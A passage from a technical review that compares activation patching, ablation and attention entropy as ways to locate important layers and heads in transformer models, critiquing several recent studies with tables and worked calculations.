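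The same paper describes a "deep-to-shallow" order during training. In a 573-million-parameter model, the entropies of heads within each deep layer spread apart early in training, while those within each shallow layer spread apart more gradually. This order doesn't show which layer does what in a forward pass.

*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) shows that the layer with the highest attention-based score can change without a matching change in ability. Liu trained small six-layer models on sequences from an artificial grammar and scored each layer by how much its attention varied with a token's place in the grammatical tree. On the hardest test, the score was highest in the first layer of models that read left to right and in the last layer of models that read in both directions, at 0.51 in each. Liu reports comparable performance from the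 two. On another test, the left-to-right models scored highest in their second layer. Only an intervention could establish whether the high-scoring layer performed the computation in either case.

### Effects that come from depth alone

Patching has a bias of its own. A patch at the last position of a late layer has few layers left to overwrite it. Suppose that each layer of a 40-layer model preserves 95% of the patched difference and that no layer is special in any way. A patch after layer $l$ then has an effect of

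$$0.95^{\,40-l}$$

which is 0.21 at layer 10, 0.60 at layer 30 and 0.95 at layer 39. A researcher could easily take this curve for a computation that happens late.

At earlier positions the bias is reversed, because a patch there works only if a later attention layer reads it. We should therefore expect an effect to fade at a word in the middle of the prompt and grow at the end, and only the depth of the change is informative. In the "dog" or "cat" experiment, the effect had to move from the number to the end of the prompt at some layer, but the later change from the outcome of the test to the answer word didn't have to happen. The newline in the rhyming experiment didn't have to matter either, and it had no such role in most models.

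Activations also grow with depth. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) studied how seven language models represent time horizons, from "tomorrow" to five hundred years ahead. The residual-stream vectors became ten to a hundred times longer from the first layers to the last, and the distances between the vectors for different horizons also grew. Adding a vector of fixed length is therefore a much stronger intervention in an early layer than in a late one. Gupta and Shenk could read the horizon from the activations at nearly every layer, so finding it at a particular layer doesn't help to show when the model computes it. The heads that represented the horizon most strongly were almost entirely different from those that controlled its effect on the output.

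Patching an early layer can also have a weak effect because later layers compute the same information again. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, tested this in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to classify images. Linear probes could estimate the distance to the surface in each image patch. For 20 pairs of images, Sanghavi swapped only the part of the vectors along the probe's direction, then measured how much of the change the probes at later layers still detected.

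| Layer of the swap | One layer later | Two layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 6% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% |

Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly recomputes distance from the rest of the vector, and that the signal is most stable in the middle layers. If so, a patch at layer 1 could fail even if layer 1 had done useful work, because later layers could use the other information in the residual stream to undo the change.

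Another possible explanation is that the direction that encodes distance changes from one layer to the next. Sanghavi trained a separate probe for each layer, so the swapped component could remain unchanged in the residual stream while the next layer's probe, which has a different direction, detected only part of it. Comparing the directions of neighbouring probes would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also didn't measure the model's classifications, so it doesn't show whether the model uses distance at all.

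The same study claims that the network finds edges first, at layers 5 and 6, and distance two or three layers later. The distance probe had the same average error, 0.0875, at layer 5 as at layer 8, where Sanghavi places the peak.

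## Patching, ablation and entropy applied to the same model

Patching, ablation and attention entropy agree less than we might expect about the layer where a head does important work. Gupta and colleagues used all three on TabPFN-2.5 and concluded that entropy and patching agree about where its most important head is active, but their own figures and larger comparisons in language models show less agreement.

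### Three measures on TabPFN-2.5

TabPFN-2.5 receives a table of labelled rows and predicts the label of a new row in one forward pass, without further training. The version studied has 18 layers with three heads each. Every layer has one attention step across rows and another across the features within a row, and the analysis covers only the second. The model groups the features into blocks and adds a block for the label, so each head spreads its attention over blocks instead of words.

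They drew the features from a standard normal distribution and used two tasks. In the first, the label was $a \cdot b + c$, and each row had 4 blocks. In the second, it was the squared sum of 50 features, and each row had 35 blocks:

$$y = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{50} x_i\Big)^2$$

The table gives each head's largest patching effect, largest ablation effect and lowest normalised entropy (0 for attention to a single block, 1 for an even spread). σ is one standard deviation. For the second task, the patching result is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean predictions that the patch closed.

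| Task | Head | Patching peak | Ablation peak | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a \cdot b + c$ | 0 | 0.228σ, layer 13 | 0.015σ, layer 13 | 0.22, layer 0 |
| | 1 | 0.196σ, layer 12 | 0.016σ, layer 12 | 0.61, layer 0 |
| | 2 | 0.228σ, layer 6 | 0.076σ, layer 0 | 0.21, layer 6 |
| Squared sum | 0 | 13.2%, layer 5 | 0.023σ, layer 15 | 0.22, layer 0 |
| | 1 | −25.5%, layer 17 | 0.035σ, layer 17 | 0.63, layer 6 |
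| | 2 | −18.5%, layer 13 | 0.074σ, layer 16 | 0.21, layer 6 |

Head 2 has the largest ablation effect on both tasks, about five times the next head's on the first task and twice the next head's on the second. With patching, all three heads have similar peaks on the first task, and head 1 has the largest effect on the second. The two methods can differ like this because ablation also removes whatever the head does identically in the clean and corrupted runs.

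Their whole-layer patches don't help to locate anything, because full recovery there holds by construction.

### Did the important layer move?

Head 2's ablation peak is at layer 0 on the first task and layer 16 on the second. Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute this shift to the second task's greater complexity, and present it as part of the model's temporal specialisation. But on the second task head 2 also has a peak of 0.066σ at layer 0, only 0.008σ below its peak at layer 16, so a slightly different result would have made layer 0 the "dominant layer" on both tasks.

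The second task seems to have added a late site. Head 2 matters at layer 0 on both tasks. On the first, no other combination of head and layer had an ablation effect much above 0.016σ, while on the second, head 2 reached 0.074σ at layer 16. This large change doesn't depend on which of two similar peaks is higher. Its cause is unclear because there are only two tasks, and they differ in the number of features and blocks as well as in the formula.

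The effect at layer 0 is also ambiguous because, as with the early-layer heads in GPT-2 small, damage there can spread to every later layer regardless of what the head does. The study lacks the matched controls that Huang used, although a layer with only three heads has few to match. The effect is at least stable across sample sizes, at 0.078σ with 64 samples and 0.076σ with 512.

### Entropy against the two interventions

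The claim that entropy and patching converge rests on head 2. On the first task, its patching peak and its lowest entropy are both at layer 6. On the second task, its patching peak is at layer 13, where its entropy is 0.31. Gupta and colleagues also call this an entropy minimum, apparently because heads 0 and 1 spread their attention more widely there. But head 2's own entropy is lower at layer 6 (0.21) and at layer 0 (0.24). Its effective number of attended blocks is about 3.0 at layer 13 and 2.1 at layer 6.

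Head 2's entropy at layer 6 is the same on both tasks, although its patching peak moves by seven layers. So its lowest entropy doesn't reflect the change in the intervention results.

For each pair of measures, the table gives six comparisons, one per head and task. The patching and ablation peaks fall on the same layer in three of them. The patching peak and the lowest entropy coincide once, and the ablation peak and the lowest entropy never do. Gupta and colleagues show entropy only for the five of 18 layers that they call key layers. If every patching peak fell on one of those five, picking one of them at random for each comparison would produce about one match in six. A match is even less surprising if they chose the five because of the intervention results. A head's lowest entropy could also be at a layer they don't show.

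Head 0 in layer 0 is the clearest case against using entropy to find important heads. Its entropy is 0.22 on both tasks, close to head 2's, yet ablating it has almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that selective attention is "necessary but not sufficient" for a head to matter.

The "necessary" half doesn't fit their data either. Head 1's entropy is never below 0.61 at the layers shown, but on the second task ablating it at layer 17 has an effect of 0.035σ, nearly half of head 2's peak. It may be more selective at a layer they left out, so this isn't a strict counterexample. Still, there is no reason to expect selectivity on this task. A head that attends equally to all 35 blocks outputs

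$$z = \frac{1}{35}\sum_{j=1}^{35} v_j$$

which is proportional to a sum over the blocks. Adding up the features is the first step in computing the squared sum, so a head with the highest possible entropy could do exactly the work the task requires.

### Patches that move the prediction the wrong way

The two largest patching effects on the second task are negative. Gupta and colleagues corrupted the input by adding 3 to each of ten features, which changed the average prediction by 1.81. Inserting head 1's clean output at layer 17 moved the prediction about 0.46 further from its clean value. They suggest that by this depth the corrupted run had diverged so far that a clean activation conflicted with its other activations.

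This is plausible, partly because the corruption was severe. It added 30 to a sum whose standard deviation is normally about 7, so the corrupted rows may well have been off-distribution. A negative effect shows that the head's output influences the prediction at that layer, but not that the head carries information that helps restore the answer. It is therefore weak evidence that a head computes something useful at layer 13 or 17.

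An earlier corruption, which replaced 25 of the 50 features with random values, failed for a different reason. It changed the average prediction by only about 0.05. If the new values come from the same distribution as the old ones, the average squared sum is 50 before and after the replacement. The label rises in some rows and falls in others, and these changes cancel in the average. The recovery score divides by the gap between the average predictions, so a random fluctuation of 0.01 in the patched prediction would count as a recovery of 20%. With 512 samples, some heads' scores looked large, but the peaks changed with the random seed.

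Gupta and colleagues rightly discarded these results. Measuring the gap separately for each row would have avoided the cancellation, since most individual predictions had an error to repair.

### What a single block can reveal

They also patched the output of the attention step one block at a time. On the first task, they corrupted $b$. In layers 0 to 4, patching the block labelled $b$ restored more than 100% of the gap, and patching the block labelled $a$ restored about 55%. Patching the label block had almost no effect in the early layers but restored about 100% by layer 17, which is expected because the model's prediction is read from that block. The shift in effect from the $a$ and $b$ blocks to the label block is more informative, and it was complete by about layer 13.

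However, the names of the blocks are doubtful. According to the paper, the model preprocesses the three inputs into seven values: an original and a transformed copy of each, plus an identifying value called a fingerprint. It then packs consecutive values three to a block, giving blocks of three, three and one, which can't correspond to $a$, $b$ and $c$.

The result for $c$ also suggests a mix-up. Ablating the block assigned to $c$ changed the prediction by only 1%, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to $c$'s purely additive role. But $a \cdot b$ and $c$ both have a variance of 1, so $c$ accounts for half of the variation in the label, and a model that ignored it would predict badly. If the last block contains only the fingerprint, we should expect an effect of about 1%.

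On the second task, patching any single feature block recovered almost nothing at any layer. Gupta and colleagues explain that the label depends on all 50 features together, so no single block can localise the computation. This explanation fits a small recovery better than a near-zero one. Adding 3 to each of ten features raises the average label from 50 to 950. In a model that computed the formula exactly, correcting one of those features would lower the average to 779, a 19% recovery. The near-zero result may therefore reflect how the patch works in this model as well as the nature of the task.

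The patches at single positions along the sequence of rows have a similar problem. With one test row, patching its position restored the whole prediction, but with 64 test rows, no single patch restored the average. Each patch directly corrects only one of the 64 predictions, so the result with 64 rows would look much the same even if each prediction were computed entirely at its own position.

### Suppressing attention from a chosen layer onward

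Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, combined entropy with an intervention on many layers at once. In Pythia-410M, a GPT-style model with 24 layers, they removed the attention output of every layer from a chosen one onward. They did this at every position except the last, where the model predicts the next word, and left the MLPs running. They repeated the experiment with each layer as the starting point.

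One prompt was "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". A decoder predicts the next token at every position, so this prompt gave predictions after both "recognition" and "symbolic". The table shows how far the suppression moved the uncertainty of those predictions (the entropy over next tokens, not over attention) from its normal value, in nats.

| First suppressed layer | After "recognition" | After "symbolic" |
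|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.77 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| 18 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 23 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The general decline is partly due to the design, since starting at layer 0 removes the attention output of 24 layers and starting at layer 23 removes that of only one. Comparing the two words is more informative because the same number of layers is suppressed for both. The change after "recognition" stays below 0.7 nats from layer 12 on, while the change after "symbolic" is still 1.4 nats at layer 16 and doesn't drop below 0.5 until layer 18. So the prediction after "symbolic" seems to depend on attention up to a later layer, although one prompt isn't enough to tell why.

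The prediction can change even when one of these numbers barely does. With suppression from layer 0, the gap between the two highest logits after "symbolic" was 0.118, close to the normal 0.126, but the uncertainty rose from 4.66 to 8.50 nats. KL divergence would have shown such changes, but Nishikawa and colleagues didn't compute it for these experiments.

They also recorded attention entropy at the two words, averaged over all heads in layers 12 to 23. When they moved the start of the suppression from layer 2 to layer 3, the entropy for "recognition" fell sharply and the change in the prediction shrank from 5.13 to 0.85 nats. These results alone don't show that more concentrated attention stabilised the prediction.

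The experiment rules that out because suppression removes what attention writes at the word, while the model still computes the attention pattern. When suppression starts at layer 12 or earlier, every pattern in the average belongs to a head whose output at that word has been deleted, so those patterns can't affect the prediction there. Their entropy changes because the queries and keys come from a residual stream already altered by the intervention. Nishikawa and colleagues therefore use entropy to describe what accompanies the intervention, and warn that a change in it may be a consequence of what happens in the network rather than a cause. When suppression starts after layer 12, the average also mixes layers from before and after the starting point, which makes it even harder to interpret.

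They conclude that attention mainly gathers context and that the MLPs then refine the prediction. A second experiment, which suppressed one or the other at every position, only partly supports this. For the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", suppressing the MLPs from layer 4 lowered the model's original first choice to rank 112, while suppressing attention lowered it to rank 8. From layer 12, suppressing attention had the larger effect, lowering it to rank 6, compared with rank 2 for the MLPs. But suppressing the MLPs from layer 12 changed the prediction's uncertainty much more, by 5.03 nats compared with 0.56 for attention. All these results come from one model and a handful of prompts, and the experiments set outputs to zero, which may itself push the model off-distribution.

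### Comparisons across many heads

Larger studies have tested whether entropy can identify heads a model doesn't need. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of scoring heads in 14 language models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Under one score, a head was inactive if its average attention entropy was low, because low entropy can mean that the head is attending to a sink. Other scores used the attention weight on the first token, the length of the value vectors, or the length of the head's output. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive and measured how many they could zero before accuracy fell by more than 1%.

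Low entropy was not the best score for choosing which heads to remove in any of the 14 models on any of the three benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best score for eight models was the length of a head's output compared with others in its layer. Using the best alternative score for each model made it possible to remove 12.2% of heads on average, compared with 4.6% using the weight on the first token. The 12.2% figure is somewhat inflated because the best score was chosen after seeing the results. But the ranking makes sense, because entropy leaves out the value vectors.

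*Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that low-entropy heads are specialized and worth keeping. Its importance score uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a head, much as attribution patching does. The researchers permanently removed heads from BERT and averaged its scores on eight language tasks. The intact model averaged 86.8.

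| Heads removed first | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 |
| Lowest entropy | 86.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Lowest importance | 86.4 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| Lowest combined score | 86.5 | 85.2 | 81.4 |

Removing the 10% of heads with the lowest entropy did slightly less harm than removing random heads, but removing the lowest 30% did much more. This suggests that the low-entropy heads include both idle and important ones, which would explain why the two groups of researchers started from opposite assumptions and both found some support. The gradient-based score did far better than entropy alone. Adding entropy to it gained 0.7 points with 30% of heads removed and 1.9 with 50% removed, but Choi and colleagues tuned the balance between the two scores for each task and pruning level, so the true gain may be smaller.

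Other properties of attention patterns can be just as poor a guide. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* ranked 324 heads in the gene model Geneformer by how well their attention matched known links between genes. Ablating the top 50 produced no significant drop in the model's score, while ablating 20 random heads lowered it slightly but reliably, from 0.704 to 0.697. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared attention with patching by position in a transformer trained on a number-theory task. The model attended most to the entries for the primes 11 and 13. Patching had the largest effect at 31, which received almost no attention, and 11 wasn't among the top ten.

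Attention entropy sometimes correctly indicates which layer matters. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), one layer had concentrated attention and another had diffuse attention. Patching the concentrated layer alone recovered as much of the logit difference as patching both, so patching the diffuse layer added nothing. The researchers could conclude this only because they had patched both layers.

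In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used entropy to choose which heads to test. They gave Dutch language models short stories that end with a claim such as "Megan again ate an apple". This story had four versions, in which Megan had earlier eaten either an apple or a pear, and the story also mentioned a second fruit, again an apple or a pear, that she had not eaten. In a medium-sized GPT-2 model, they found the 25 heads whose entropy differed most between two of the versions and removed what those heads read. This changed the model's surprisal at "apple" in three of the four versions. They suggest that these heads track coherence.

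A simpler explanation is that the heads may just copy repeated words, since the unaffected version is the only one in which the word "apple" doesn't appear earlier. Takmaz and colleagues also don't report ablating random heads for comparison, so it is unclear whether the heads chosen by entropy matter more than others.

### Reading a disagreement

When the measures disagree, the kind of disagreement can suggest what to test next.

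| Result | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation has an effect, patching has little | The head does the same work in both runs, or the replacement value does the damage | Use a different corrupted input; ablate with a mean instead of zero |
| Patching has an effect, ablation has little | Other components compensate or carry the same information | Ablate the likely backups as well |
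| Patching moves the output the wrong way | The head normally opposes the answer, or its clean output conflicts with the corrupted run | Patch the corrupted output into the clean run |
| Low entropy, little causal effect | The head attends to a sink, or later layers ignore what it writes | Check which position it attends to and how long its output is |
| High entropy, clear causal effect | The head averages or adds up information | Force it to attend equally everywhere and see whether the output changes |

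Head 2 at layer 0 of TabPFN probably suits the first test, and head 0 at the same layer probably suits the fourth. Head 1 at layer 17 would be a good candidate for the last test, because the squared sum gives that test values to add.

Agreement between patching and ablation is useful evidence because the two methods can fail for different reasons. On TabPFN's first task, the effects of heads 0 and 1 peak at the same layers under both methods, so those layers are better supported than any identified by one method alone, even though the ablation effects are small. Agreement with entropy adds much less, because a head with low entropy may have a large effect on the output or none. It would add more if researchers correlated entropy with causal effects across all 54 combinations of head and layer in TabPFN instead of matching peaks. That would show whether entropy predicts causal effects in the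 model or just happened to match one peak.
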